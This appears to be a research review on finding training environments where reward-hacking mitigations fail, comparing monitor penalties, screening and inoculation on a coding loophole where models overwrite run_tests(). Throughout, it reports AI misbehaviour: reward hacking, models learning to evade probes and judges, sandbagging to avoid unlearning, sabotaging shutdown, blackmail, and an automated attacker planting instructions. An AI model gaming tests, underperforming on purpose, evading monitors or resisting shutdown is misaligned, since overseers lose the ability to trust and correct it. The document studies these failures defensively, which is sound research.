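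The researchers tested two search algorithms on seven fixed models with 12 principles. The first trains the category generator by reinforcement learning. The second keeps a pool of the queries that produced the worst answers, prompts a strong language model to identify what they have in common, and turns the reply into a new category. It then tries queries from random categories and from broader versions of the best category, made by dropping some of its attributes. Both algorithms beat random sampling in every setting, but the second tended to improve faster, especially with a small budget, which makes it the better one to adapt for an environment search.

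Some failures depended on a combination of features. Questions about the future of technology were far more likely to produce answers about AI supremacy if they were in Chinese and also asked for a list. Eshuijs and colleagues found something similar in training, where the chatbot's role and the users' writing style both influenced whether larger models exploited people. Changing one feature at a time could miss such combinations.

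In an environment search, a category might be "coding tasks with readable tests that the model can rarely solve honestly". Testing five environments per category with three arms and three seeds takes 45 runs per category, so a budget of 900 runs covers 20 categories. With one seed instead of three, it covers 60. The average for a category might then be almost as reliable, but nobody could tell whether an odd result came from the environment or the seed.

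### Training the attacker along with the defenders

The target models don't change during any of these searches. By contrast, OpenAI trained *GPT-Red*, an attacker model, by self-play at the same time as a varied group of defender models. The attacker earned reward for causing a valid failure, such as getting a defender to follow instructions planted by a third party. The defenders earned reward for resisting and finishing their original task. As the defenders improved, the attacker had to find stronger and more varied attacks. Each scenario specified what the attacker could control and what counted as success.

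OpenAI then tested the attacker against the fixed model GPT-5.1 in scenarios outside the attacker's training. The attacker succeeded in 84% of them, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. OpenAI also used its attacks to train GPT-5.6, and GPT-5.6 Sol now fails on 0.05% of the attacker's direct attempts to plant instructions. This low failure rate is weaker evidence of general robustness, because the model had trained on attacks from the same attacker. OpenAI says that scaling up self-play has continued to uncover new threats.

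Self-play is poorly suited to searching over environments. Scoring each of the attacker's proposals would take nine training runs, so a single update based on 16 proposals would take 144 runs and 1,728 GPU-hours. Prompting a strong language model with the archive to generate new variants would take far less compute. The target also has to start each run from the same base model. If it kept its training from earlier trials, as GPT-Red's defenders did, a later environment might look harmless only because the target had already learned to resist the hack.

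### Ways to make the search cheaper

This table shows how several economies would change the cost of 10,800 GPU-hours. Each row changes only one thing.

| Economy | GPU-hours | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Use a small model that trains in half an hour on one GPU | 450 | Failures that appear only in larger models |
| Stop every run after 50 of 200 steps | 2,700 | Hacks that take longer to learn |
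| Start with one run without M, and drop the half of the environments where no hack appears | 6,000 | Loopholes that the first run happened not to find |
| Successive halving by training steps | 3,350 | Failures that develop late |
| Successive halving by seeds | 6,300 | Failures that occur in only some runs |
| Use a cheap predictor to choose 25 of the 100 environments | 2,700, plus the cost of the predictor | Failures unlike those used to build the predictor |

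Small models save the most compute but may behave differently from larger ones. In two of the three environments tested by Eshuijs and colleagues, exploitation grew with model size. Anthropic's work with automated alignment researchers provides some evidence that results can carry over to larger models, since the best mitigation stayed effective on a model 4.5 times larger. But a search depends on failures carrying over, and this result only shows that a success did. A reasonable compromise would be to search with a small model, then use a larger one to retest the worst environments and a random sample of the others, since only the random sample can reveal failures that the first search missed.

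Short runs can miss reward hacking because models often learn it late. In the coding environment of Wong and colleagues, hacking rose sharply after about 80 to 100 steps, so a 50-step run would have shown almost none. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, models learned to hack very slowly, if at all. The researchers got high rates within their budget only by explicitly telling the models to look for hacks, which they considered too unlike ordinary training. Such prompts can shorten a trial, but they also change the environment being tested.

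A mitigation that only delays hacking appears to prevent it entirely if the run is short enough. The run with the mitigation should therefore be at least as long as the run without it, and preferably longer.

Researchers can stop the arm without M soon after the hack becomes common, since the arm has then served its main purpose. Stopping halfway saves half of the run but loses the final hacking rate that $q$ requires. They would then have to compare the arms at the same step or use a simpler score, such as whether hacking passed 50%. Stopping the arm with M because no hacking has appeared yet is much riskier. One of the models trained by Eshuijs and colleagues showed no exploitation at first and then changed sharply halfway through.

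Successive halving gives every candidate a small budget, drops the worse half, and gives the rest more. For the table, all 100 environments train for 25 steps, the 50 most promising failures continue to step 50, the top 25 to step 100, and the top 12 to the end. This cuts training compute by more than two-thirds. But if hacking starts at around step 90, the first two cuts are practically random, and only about a quarter of the real failures remain in the search at step 100.

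Halving by seeds avoids this problem because every run is full length. All environments get one seed per arm, the best 50 get a second and the best 25 get a third. But a mitigation may fail in only some runs. If it fails in one out of three, a single seed will miss the failure two times out of three.

The control arms, which omit the mitigation, are the same for every mitigation, so they can be shared without loss. Sharing them reduces the number of runs needed to test five mitigations on the same 100 environments from 4,500 to 2,100.

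### Predicting failures before training

*SimHack* replaces most of the training with a small simulation. For each training problem, it tracks the probability that the model's answer is correct, a hack or something else. At every step, it draws simulated answers from these probabilities and then updates them. In simplified form, the update is

$$S_{t+1} \propto \alpha(B_t) \odot S_t + \beta(B_t)$$

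$S_t$ contains the probabilities at step $t$, $B_t$ counts the simulated answers of each kind, and $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. The factor $\alpha$ strengthens or weakens existing behaviour, and $\beta$ adds changes that don't depend on how common the behaviour already was. Both let a hack on one problem make hacks on other problems more likely.

Because sampling is random, a rare hack can be missing from many batches in a row, so similar runs can start learning it at very different times.

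The simulator, fitted to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, predicted when hacking would become dominant in eight new set-ups with a 4-billion-parameter model, with a typical error of 11.3%. Estimates based on five real runs of the same set-up were off by 23.5%, because the timing varies so much between seeds. Estimates from a search that uses only three runs per set-up may therefore also be unreliable.

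*SimHack* can't evaluate a new loophole, because it needs reference runs from the same environment and problem pool. The researchers varied model size, task order, learning rate and the number of answers per problem, but not the mitigation. In a search, the method would be most useful for choosing these settings once an environment is in the archive.

In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) predict failures by reading the training data. Their forecaster estimates whether fine-tuning a target model on a dataset will significantly increase a particular failure, such as sycophancy. A language model first inspects the data and rates how coherently the data pushes towards that failure and how strongly it pushes towards misbehaviour of any kind. A simple statistical model then combines these ratings with how often the failure appeared in earlier experiments and how often the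 target model showed it before training.

The researchers tested the forecaster on datasets it had not seen and on five models more capable than those used to build it. Its AUROC was 0.80, meaning it ranked a case where the failure emerged above a case where it didn't 80% of the time. Guessing would give 0.50, and frontier models asked directly for a forecast scored between 0.48 and 0.65. The forecaster also did better than language models that could see how weaker models had behaved after training on the same data, which suggests that forecasting from small models' results is harder than it seems.

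The forecaster was right about 70% of the time on a test set with equal numbers of failures and non-failures. Suppose 22 of 100 candidates would really fail, close to the share in the original test set, and that the forecaster is equally accurate on failures and non-failures. It would keep 39 candidates, including 15 of the 22 failures. A search that trained only on those 39 would skip 61% of the training runs but miss about a third of the failures. Testing a few rejected candidates would help show how many failures the forecaster misses.

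These figures come from supervised fine-tuning on small datasets, with failure measured by multiple-choice questions. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own training data during training, so a forecaster has less to read in advance. The forecaster could still read the tasks and the reward rule, but it is unknown whether that would be enough.

### Searching over training data and loopholes

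Searches over training data are further along than searches over environments. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) estimates how much each harmful example contributes to making a model broadly misaligned. Training on one selection of 5% of the harmful data led to misalignment rates of up to 60%, while another selection of the same size led to 20%. Results from a random sample can therefore badly understate how much misalignment the dataset could cause. In October 2026, Balcells Obeso and colleagues reported an automated search that found training data which passed screening but still misaligned a small model.

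The effect of harmful examples can also depend on what they are mixed with. In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on examples of reward hacking whose prompts asked for the hack. The model gave misaligned answers about 7% of the time, similar to its rate before fine-tuning. The researchers then added clean examples with ordinary prompts, so that only 20% of the data showed hacking. The rate rose to 16% when prompts asked for the hack, but didn't change with ordinary prompts. They suggest that the clean examples taught the model to associate the bad behaviour with prompts that asked for the hack instead of with the task.

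Developers usually train on many environments together, so something similar could happen in reinforcement learning. A search that tests each environment alone would miss it, as would a predictor that evaluates each one separately. Adding a fixed set of ordinary tasks to every trial would partly fix this with little extra compute.

The hack agent in *MiMo-V2.6* searches environments directly for loopholes, so no trial requires a training run. It starts from loopholes seen in early experiments, such as solutions left in cached files, and both checks for these and looks for new ones. A search for environments where mitigations fail could keep the unpatched copies of these environments as candidates. Each would come with an exploit known to work and a patched version to serve as the loophole-free control.

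## Checking that a failure found by search is real

An environment can look worst in a search because the mitigation really fails there, or because a few training runs happened to go badly. The more environments a search tries, the more likely it is that the worst result is due to chance.

### Why the worst result overstates the failure

Suppose a mitigation has the same 5% failure rate in each of 200 environments. Researchers train ten times in each, with different seeds, and count the runs in which the model ends up hacking. Each environment has about a 1% chance of three or more failures, but the chance that at least one of the 200 has that many is 90%. The worst environment will usually show three failures in ten, which makes its failure rate look like 30%, six times the true rate. In about one search out of five, it will show four or more.

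This is the winner's curse. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, measure it on leaderboards of language models, where the top score reflects luck as well as ability. Applied to a search, their definition becomes

$$\text{overstatement} = \mathbb{E}\left[\hat{F}(\hat{\theta}) - F(\hat{\theta})\right]$$

where $\hat{\theta}$ is the environment that looked worst, $\hat{F}$ is its measured failure rate and $F$ is its true one. In the example, the overstatement is about 26 percentage points. For the top score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, Xu and colleagues estimate only 0.9 points, largely because each score averages 500 tasks instead of ten runs. The overstatement shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of runs, so halving it takes four times as many.

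Repeating only the environment that the search selected takes much less compute than repeating the whole search. If that environment's true failure rate is 5%, ten fresh runs would produce half a failure on average, and no failures at all 60% of the time. Researchers should decide in advance how many fresh runs to do and how many failures would confirm the result. With 20 fresh runs and a threshold of four failures, an environment with a true rate of 5% would pass 1.6% of the time, and one with a true rate of 30% would pass 89% of the time. If researchers test ten harmless environments, each with a true rate of 5%, the chance that at least one passes is about 15%, so a long shortlist needs a higher threshold.

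The original runs shouldn't count towards the new estimate. If the 20 fresh runs show one failure, adding them to the original three in ten gives four in 30, or 13%, which is still far too high an estimate. The fresh runs also have to be new training runs. Generating another thousand answers from the ten trained models would measure those models more precisely, but the results would still reflect any luck in their training. The arm without the mitigation needs repeating too, because a search for the largest share of hacking that survives the mitigation favours environments where the models in that arm happened to hack unusually little.

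When more training is too expensive, researchers can split the runs they have. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) do this in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* for prompts that a search has tuned on a benchmark. They freeze the shortlist of prompts, repeatedly split a separate set of test questions in two, use one part to weight the prompts and the other to score them, and average the results. With ten runs per environment, researchers could use five to pick the worst environment and the other five to estimate its failure rate. In the example, this would bring the estimate back to 5% on average. This works only if the search hasn't used all ten runs to decide which environments to keep.

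### The twelve-factor study

Selection can mislead through luck, but it can also mislead when researchers adjust an environment until a model misbehaves and then use the same environment to explain why. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) dealt with this second problem in *Propensity Inference*, a large study at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models.

The researchers built 11 environments in which a model could, without being told to, do something that people would disapprove of. In one, an assistant decides which messages the chief executive should see and can suppress a message that recommends discontinuing the assistant. In another, a spam filter can dismiss a security alert about an AI system. The researchers varied 12 factors independently and collected 628,653 samples from 23 models. They call six factors strategic because these affect whether misbehaving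 would help the model achieve a goal.

| Factor | What it varies | Effect on misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Goal instruction (strategic) | Whether the prompt gives the model a goal | Large, usually an increase |
| Goal conflict (strategic) | Whether people's aims clash with the model's | Large, usually an increase |
| Threat (strategic) | Whether the model faces replacement or restriction | Less consistent |
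| Oversight (strategic) | Whether people will review its actions | Inconsistent, less often large |
| Efficacy (strategic) | Whether misbehaving would achieve anything | Small |
| Reasoning privacy (strategic) | Whether people can supposedly read its reasoning | Less consistent |
| Instruction against misalignment | From encouraging creativity to forbidding deception | Large |
| Instruction on independence | From acting alone to consulting people | Large |
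| Instruction on reasoning | How to think about the task | Smaller |
| Filler | Amount of irrelevant material | Varies by developer |
| Date | When the scenario takes place | No consistent direction |
| Reasoning tag | Label around the written reasoning | Very small |

They then fitted a logistic model, which turns a sum of effects into a probability:

$$P(\text{misbehaviour}) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(-b - c_1(x_1) - \dots - c_{12}(x_{12})\right)}$$

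Here $x_i$ is the setting of factor $i$, $c_i(x_i)$ is the effect of that setting, and $b$ is a baseline for each pair of model and environment. An effect of 0.69 doubles the odds of misbehaviour, which raises a rate of 5% to 9.5% or a rate of 50% to 67%. In terms of odds, a rise from 1% to 5% is a much bigger change than a rise from 50% to 54%.

To compare the two groups of factors, the researchers measured how much each group improved the model's fit to the data. If the strategic factors alone improve it by $A$, the others alone by $B$ and all 12 together by $C$, the strategic share is

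$$\frac{A - B + C}{2C}$$

Hypothetical improvements of 60, 50 and 100 would give a share of 55%. The actual share was slightly over half, with most models between 30% and 70%, so the two groups explained behaviour about equally. Six models had too little data to include. There was no clear trend as models became more capable.

An equal split is hard to interpret because it depends on which factors the researchers chose and how prominently they wrote them into each scenario. The split also differed widely between environments. The researchers warn that their efficacy cues were subtler than their goal conflicts, which often took up several paragraphs, so the small effect of efficacy is only weak evidence that models ignore consequences.

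### Circular analysis

The first versions of these environments typically produced no misbehaviour, so the researchers had to modify them until some appeared. This can lead to circular analysis, which *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* describes as using the same data to choose what to test and then to test it. In its example, researchers find no overall change in a group of neurons' activity, so they divide the neurons by their initial activity. The neurons that started low then seem to respond by becoming more active, but this could just be low readings returning to normal.

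In an example from Järviniemi and colleagues, researchers write a scenario in which an AI model faces shutdown, see no misbehaviour, and keep editing the scenario until some appears. Then they remove the threat of shutdown, and the misbehaviour declines. The researchers chose every edit because it helped produce misbehaviour with the threat present, so almost any change to the finished scenario would probably reduce the misbehaviour. The decline therefore doesn't show that the model was protecting itself.

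The same mistake is easy to make with the 200 identical environments. Someone takes the one that failed in three of ten training runs, changes an irrelevant detail such as a file name, and trains ten more times. The expected number of failures in the new runs is 0.5, so the original file name appears to have caused the earlier failures. To avoid this, researchers should rerun the unchanged environment alongside the edited one.

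The study's two main precautions were to test each environment edit on randomly drawn combinations of the 12 factors, not only on the combination most likely to cause trouble, and to draw the test models at random. The researchers also registered their questions and analysis in advance and listed where they later departed from the plan.

The precautions weren't perfect. Goal conflict was present in 75% of samples and a threat of replacement in 50%, so edits that worked under those conditions had more influence on the final environments. The researchers think this was a minor problem. They also say the precautions make the comparison between factors fairer but don't show how models would behave in more natural settings.

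### What carries over to training environments

This study tested finished models, so its results don't predict which factors would make a mitigation fail during training. A model that responds strongly to a goal conflict in a prompt may learn nothing from it if the conflict doesn't affect its reward.

The same precautions apply to a search that edits environments until a monitor penalty fails. The search should test each edit across several loopholes, prompts and base models, drawn at random. Otherwise we can't tell which of them mattered. Changing factors independently also makes better use of training runs. Four factors with two settings each give 16 combinations, and five seeds per combination make 80 runs. Each factor's effect then comes from comparing the 40 runs at one setting with the 40 at the other.

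A training run can produce thousands of test answers, but they all come from one model with one training history. Treating them as independent makes the effects look far more certain than they are. Twelve factors are therefore probably too many for a budget of a few hundred runs, and factors that matter only in combination would be even harder to detect.

### Other explanations for a failure

A failure that recurs in fresh runs isn't due to chance, but researchers may still misinterpret it. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a 2026 forum post, lists ten alarming behaviours for which investigators later found more innocent explanations, such as confusion or a prompt that nudged the model.

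Ambiguous instructions are a common cause of apparent failures. In an experiment by Palisade Research, models solving maths problems learned partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down, and some sabotaged the shutdown. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* tested Gemini 2.5 Pro in a similar environment. When told in advance to allow the shutdown, the model complied immediately in 84% of runs. When also told that this took priority over the maths, it complied in all 1,000 runs. It still did so when told it would be wiped and replaced.

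Palisade's own clearer wording reduced the resistance but didn't eliminate it. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, Palisade's published study of 13 models over more than 100,000 trials, also found that wording mattered. A commenter on the Google DeepMind post objected that the model might still see a reason to avoid shutdown but give explicit instructions more weight. The experiment can't rule this out, but it does show that the original environment was poor evidence of a drive to survive.

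Kroiz, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *How to Design Environments for Understanding Model Motives*, give advice based on more than 20 environments they built. Three of their principles are useful for a search: make the user's intention clear, don't hint at the bad behaviour, and keep the setting realistic. (The other two favour behaviour that is surprising and hard to explain, which is good practice material for investigators but unnecessary here.)

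In one of their examples, DeepSeek R1 took an arithmetic test. According to a file, models scoring above 50% would not be deployed and would undergo unlearning. R1 could score nearly 100%, but it scored 50% or less in about 60% of runs. In its reasoning, it often took the file as a request to do badly. When the researchers clarified the intention, the rate of these low scores fell to about 4%, close to R1's ordinary error rate. However, their edits also made the consequences less prominent, which may have weakened other motives.

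For a training environment, the equivalent check is to clarify the task and retrain with and without the mitigation. For example, "make all the tests pass" could reasonably include editing the tests, so a clearer prompt would be "fix the program so that it meets the specification". The new prompt should preferably not mention the hack, because forbidding it can change how quickly the model finds it. If the hacking disappears both with and without the mitigation, the original prompt probably caused it. If it disappears only with the mitigation, the mitigation works when the task is clear, which is worth reporting alongside the original failure.

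Judge errors alone can create an apparent failure. In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) re-scored the same answers with different judge models and thresholds, and the share labelled misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. A search makes this problem worse because it favours environments where the judge is wrong most often. A judge that is right 97% of the time overall could still be wrong about most answers in the winning environment, so researchers need to read a sample of those answers.

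The loophole-free control provides another check without extra training. Any hacking the judge flags there is either a false alarm or a sign of a loophole that nobody knew about. The control also shows how much bad behaviour any training would cause. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model on harmless but odd material, such as unpopular tastes in art, and 4.5% to 5.9% of its coherent answers then counted as misaligned. A similar rate after training with a loophole would not be evidence that the loophole had any effect.

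Models may also recognise that they are being tested. This can hide bad behaviour, which is also a concern for the evidence on deliberative alignment, but it can cause bad behaviour too. Gemini models sometimes treat an environment as a puzzle with an unconventional solution, or take the action they think they are being tested for. *Why Did My Model Do That?* (Singh, Kroiz et al., 2026) distinguishes working out what a test measures from merely noticing that the setting is artificial. In its experiments, Kimi K2.5 behaved nearly the same in runs where it mentioned a test as in runs where it didn't.

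That comparison is a good first step, but it misses models that recognise a test and don't mention it in their output. A stronger check is to make the environment more realistic and train again. For instance, a planted answer file could sit among ordinary project files instead of in a folder that looks like bait.

Finally, an environment may be so contrived that any model would fail. Järviniemi and colleagues asked models to check test transcripts for reward hacking before recommending deployment. In 7,107 of 7,118 samples, Llama 3.3 70B recommended deployment despite the hacking, and several other models did so more than 85% of the time. Many models had failed to read all the transcripts, so their recommendations may not have been attempts to cover up the hacking.

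The natural check is to test several models and remove the supposed trigger for the behaviour. In one environment by Singh and colleagues, a model improving a funding email discovers that the company's product helps a government track an ethnic minority. Kimi K2.5 disclosed the problem in 65% of runs. When they replaced the discovery with mundane content, the rate fell to zero, so the rest of the set-up wasn't causing the disclosures.

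A search for failed mitigations also needs a comparison arm that screens out every hacked answer, which researchers can add if the loophole has a reliable detector. If the model hacks as much in that arm as it does with the mitigation under test, the environment is too hard to be much of a test of that mitigation.

### Do contrived failures count?

People disagree about how to interpret a failure that passes all these checks but occurs in an environment no developer would build. Some argue that a claim of robustness covers every environment within its scope, so a single real exception refutes the claim. Järviniemi and colleagues accept deliberate searching when the aim is only to show that a safeguard can fail.

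The other side cares about failures that are likely in real training. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compare research on scheming AI with 1970s attempts to teach apes language, in which researchers relied on striking anecdotes and unknowingly prompted the signs they hoped to see. They criticise a study in which a model blackmailed an employee, because the scenario put the model under strong pressure and left it no other way to reach its goal. They argue that such a study shows that a model can behave badly but gives little evidence of how often it would. They suggest testing the same conflict with a story that would not alarm anyone, such as a model wavering between two desserts after receiving contradictory instructions.

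These positions need different evidence. One environment is enough to refute a claim of robustness if it falls within the claim's stated scope, the failure recurs in fresh training runs, and both controls give the expected results. The claim also has to be specific. A single failed run refutes "this mitigation always works" but not "this mitigation prevents most hacking".

To show that a failure matters in practice, researchers need a random sample of the environments developers actually use. If a mitigation works in all 60 environments of such a sample, they can be about 95% confident that it fails in fewer than 5% of the environments developers use. But random sampling is a poor way to find rare failures. To have a 95% chance of including a flaw that occurs in one environment in 1,000, researchers would need to sample about 3,000 environments, which would take 324,000 GPU-hours at 108 GPU-hours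 each.

Rare flaws still matter because developers train on many environments at once. If a flaw occurs in one of every 1,000 environments, a developer who uses 1,000 of them has a 63% chance of including at least one with the flaw. Researchers could train a model on the whole mixture to test whether one flawed environment among 1,000 would teach it a lasting habit.

Gupta and colleagues also discuss the argument that preliminary evidence should be taken seriously because calls for more evidence delayed the regulation of tobacco and fossil fuels. They agree that uncertain findings can justify monitoring and further investigation, but object to presenting them as settled. Similarly, one contrived failure of a mitigation could justify testing it in more environments before relying on it, but wouldn't show that it usually fails.

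Some contrived failures can be made realistic. Kroiz and colleagues sometimes start with an environment that produces the behaviour and remove its artificial features until it meets their principles. In a search, each removal would require retraining, but a failure that survived would satisfy both sides. Adaptive stress testing also aims for realistic failures, but it favours likely ones from the start. Kroiz and colleagues say that most of the behaviours they look for still need some contrivance in current models, but that reward hacking and deception already appear in realistic coding tasks.

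## Penalties, screening and inoculation compared in environments with a known loophole

Two linked studies by Wong, Engels and Nanda come closest to a standard benchmark for mitigations. The first is *Steering RL Training*, a forum post from December 2025, and the second is the November 2026 paper by Wong and colleagues that introduced the medical environment with the half-point for flattery. Both test several mitigations on Qwen3-4B with the same coding loophole, but their results differ on how well some of the mitigations work.

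### The coding environment

The environment has 992 medium and hard programming problems from LeetCode. A solution earns 3.0 for passing all the tests and 0.5 for correctly formatted code. The loophole, the same one as in *SimHack*, lets the model replace the real tests by writing its own run_tests() function.

An answer counts as a hack if it passes the model's own tests but fails the real ones. In the 2025 study, the model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of answers before training. After 200 training steps without a mitigation, it hacked in 79% of its answers to test problems. In another 14%, it solved the problem correctly but still replaced the tests. The control trained without the loophole stayed at about 0%.

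The researchers also checked whether the model had misunderstood the prompt. When they explained that run_tests() raises an error whenever a test case fails, the model still learned to hack, but at a rate of only about 21%. Unclear wording may account for some of the 79%, although they trained only once with the new prompt.

Wu and Tang built a nearly identical environment at about the same time and measured a hacking rate of 79.0% for Qwen3-4B. An outside user also reports on the funding page for Wong's project that the original code replicates.

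### The 2025 results

The 2025 study tested penalties and screening with several monitors, using three seeds for each combination. The penalty was 3.0, which cancels the reward for passing the tests.

The perfect monitor used the same labels as the final evaluation. To simulate weaker monitors, the researchers randomly flipped some of those labels so that the monitor was right 90% or 70% of the time. They also tried two realistic monitors, a probe and a judge. The probe was a small classifier that takes the model's internal activations as input, and the judge was the language model Claude Haiku 4.5, which read each answer.

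| Monitor | With a penalty | With screening |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | About 0% of answers hacked | 0.9% of answers hacked |
| Simulated, 90% accurate | 15% of answers hacked; 1 of 3 runs learned to hack | More hacking than with the penalty |
| Probe | 0% of answers hacked | 1 of 3 runs learned to hack |
| Judge | Little hacking, but weaker coding | 2 of 3 runs learned to hack |

With the perfect monitor, both methods produced models that programmed better than those trained without the loophole. The researchers had not expected this and could not explain it.

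With the probe penalty, no run produced more than three hacked answers during training, out of about 51,000. The probe was only 80% accurate during training, yet it did better than the simulated monitor with 90% accuracy. The judge caught 85 to 95% of hacks, but only about half of the answers it flagged were hacks. Penalizing so many honest answers probably explains the weaker coding performance.

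Across all the monitors, higher accuracy went with better coding performance (a correlation of 0.75 for penalties and 0.83 for screening). At equal accuracy, screening reduced performance by 2.3 percentage points less than penalties did. Accuracy had no significant relationship with hacking. Most runs ended with either no hacking or 40 to 60% of answers hacked, so with three seeds a single unlucky run could determine a monitor's rank. The one penalty run that went badly used the 90% monitor, so the 70% monitor appeared to do better, probably by luck.

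Inoculation prompting gave modest and unreliable protection. The researchers tried prompts that told the model to care only about passing the tests, asked it to look for exploits, or described the loophole outright. Some of the resulting models rarely hacked once the prompt was removed, while others hacked almost all the time. The most protective prompt combined the instruction to pass the tests with the description of the loophole, and it also reduced coding performance the most. In *Countdown-Code*, by contrast, a similar description of the loophole almost eliminated hacking after training.

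### When hacking pays despite a penalty

One failed run in the 2025 study shows why a fairly accurate monitor may not be enough. The monitor was 90% accurate. A flagged hack kept only the 0.5 for formatting, while a missed hack earned 3.5, so a hack earned 0.8 on average:

$$0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 3.5 = 0.8$$

An honest but wrong answer earned 0.5. Whenever the model couldn't solve a problem, hacking was still the better choice.

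This can be put more generally. Let $c$ be the reward for passing the tests, $p$ the share of problems that the model solves honestly, and $\lambda$ the penalty. Let $d$ be the share of hacks that the monitor flags and $f$ the share of honest answers that it flags by mistake. The average advantage of hacking over an honest attempt is

$$\Delta = (1-p)\,c - (d-f)\,\lambda$$

When the penalty equals the reward for passing, hacking has a higher expected reward than an honest attempt whenever $p$ is below $1 - d + f$. For the 90% monitor, $d$ is 0.9 and $f$ is 0.1, so the threshold is a solve rate of 20%, which is about where Qwen3-4B started.

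Because GRPO compares answers to the same problem, hacking can be worthwhile on some problems even if it isn't on average. On a problem that the model never solves, $p$ is 0, and any imperfect monitor leaves hacking worthwhile at this penalty. With the 90% monitor, the penalty would have to exceed 3.75 to prevent this. The researchers suggest 4.0, but warn that a larger penalty also punishes wrongly flagged honest answers more severely.

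Screening doesn't lower the reward for a hack, so any hack the monitor misses keeps its full reward of 3.5. If the monitor flags too many answers, few others remain to outweigh the missed hacks. In one screening run, the probe removed more than half of the answers, and the few hacks that got through soon dominated the updates.

### Ten seeds and less specialised monitors

The 2026 study repeated every experiment with ten seeds and doubled the length of the coding runs to 400 steps. A run counted as a failure if hacks outnumbered correct answers, or if the share of correct answers fell below half the untrained model's. The second condition covers models that largely stop solving problems, which happened in 12 of the study's 670 runs.

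The researchers began with monitors they call naive. They trained the probe on examples of deception and flattery unrelated to programming. They gave the judge, Qwen3 235B, a description of the task and of reward hacking in general, but did not mention the loophole. The penalty again equalled the reward for passing.

In most runs, the model still learned to hack. Its final coding performance was slightly above the untrained model's with the judge and slightly below it with the probe. In both cases, it was well below that of a model trained without the loophole.

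Simulated monitors with random errors did as well as the realistic ones or better, even when they were less accurate. The formula helps explain why the 90% monitor succeeded. By the time hacking usually took hold, the model solved about 35% of problems honestly, so an honest attempt was worth about 1.25 on average after penalties for false alarms, compared with 0.8 for a hack.

But the formula doesn't explain the judge's failure. Before training, the judge caught 67% of hacks and wrongly flagged 3.5% of honest answers. By those figures, hacking should have stopped being worthwhile once the model solved about 36% of problems. The equivalent threshold for the 70% monitor is 60%, so the judge should have worked clearly better than that monitor, but it didn't.

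The difference is that the judge's errors changed during training. Random errors have no pattern for a model to learn, but a real judge misses some kinds of hack more often than others, and training rewards those kinds. On the first three seeds, the judge's accuracy fell by 43% during training. Three other judges, which the model had never trained against, lost 30% to 34% on the same answers, so adding a second judge may protect less than hoped.

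Accuracy before training also did not reliably predict which judge would stay reliable during training. GLM 5.1 and Qwen3 235B scored almost the same on a fixed set of answers (85.2% and 85.7%), but the model solved 19.4% of test problems after training with GLM 5.1 as the judge, compared with 12.7% with Qwen3 235B. More capable judges generally lost less accuracy during training. Letting the judge reason before answering helped Qwen3 235B but made GLM 5.1 worse.

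A search for environments where a monitor fails can't replace training runs with tests on stored answers, because a monitor that does well on stored answers may still fail in training. A monitor that does badly on them is probably not worth training against.

Wu and Tang had somewhat more success with general-purpose monitors. They gave their judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, a similarly general prompt, and its penalty reduced hacking from 99.9% to 31.6% of answers in Phi-4-mini and from 78.9% to 23.6% in Llama 3.2 3B. They also derived a measure of shortcut-taking from pairs of sentences unrelated to programming, and cut the reward of answers that scored high on it. The better version of this method reduced hacking in Qwen3-4B from 79.0% to 18.1%. These figures are shares of answers after 200 steps, so they aren't directly comparable with a count of failed runs after 400 steps.

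### Too weak or too strong a signal

A penalty can fail because it is too weak to make hacking unprofitable. It can also be so strong that pleasing the monitor becomes the main thing the model learns. To study this, Wong and colleagues measured how much of the reward signal came from the monitor early in training, before hacking appeared:

$$D = \text{average over steps 0 to 20 of } \frac{|r_{\text{monitor}}|}{|r_{\text{format}}| + |r_{\text{correct}}|}$$

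Suppose the model solves 20% of problems, so its ordinary reward averages about 1.1. If the monitor flags 5% of answers and subtracts 3.0 from the reward for each flagged answer, the average penalty is 0.15 and $D$ is about 0.14.

The researchers varied $D$ in three ways. They varied the penalty from half to twice the reward for passing, and they changed how readily the monitor flagged an answer. They also compared screening, which gives the model the least information about the monitor, with a fixed penalty for flagged answers and with a penalty proportional to the monitor's score, which gives the most.

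A larger $D$ correlated with less hacking (−0.65). Small or rare penalties didn't stop hacking. It still earned more reward on balance, so the model had no incentive to evade the monitor. With probes, a larger $D$ also correlated, much more weakly, with signs that the model was learning to evade the monitor. At the strongest setting, a proportional penalty of twice the reward for passing, 40% of runs collapsed into giving only wrong answers.

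In one run, a probe with a very low threshold flagged about 60% of answers at the start, and the model never learned to hack, so the run was a success by the usual measures. But when the researchers tested the same probe on hacks collected from other runs, it caught only 48% of them, down from 89% before the training run. If the model had started to hack later, the probe would probably have missed much of it. A search should therefore retest the monitor on known hacks after each run, which takes little compute.

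Screening failed in a different way, with four of ten runs learning to hack even when the labels were perfect. The labels covered only successful hacks, so screening left in answers that replaced the tests but also solved the problem, and answers that replaced the tests and still failed. Training could therefore still reinforce replacing the tests. A detector for a planted loophole should probably flag every attempt to use it, whether or not the attempt raised the reward.

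### Easier problems

The researchers also varied the difficulty of the programming problems, using three sets of 992 problems each. The untrained model solved 20% of the hard set, 38% of the medium set and 49% of the easy set.

Without a monitor, all ten runs on the hard set learned to hack, compared with six of ten on the easy set. If difficulty made no difference, the four runs that didn't hack would all fall in the same set about 9% of the time, so these counts alone are only suggestive. But hacking also started about 70 steps later on the easy set, and the runs there that learned to hack ended with performance about 4 points higher. Difficulty had a similar effect in runs with a probe or judge penalty.

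One reason is that a hack gets a smaller advantage $A_i$ when other answers also pass. Its advantage is about 3.9 if it is the only one of 16 answers to pass, but only about 0.9 if eight honest answers pass as well.

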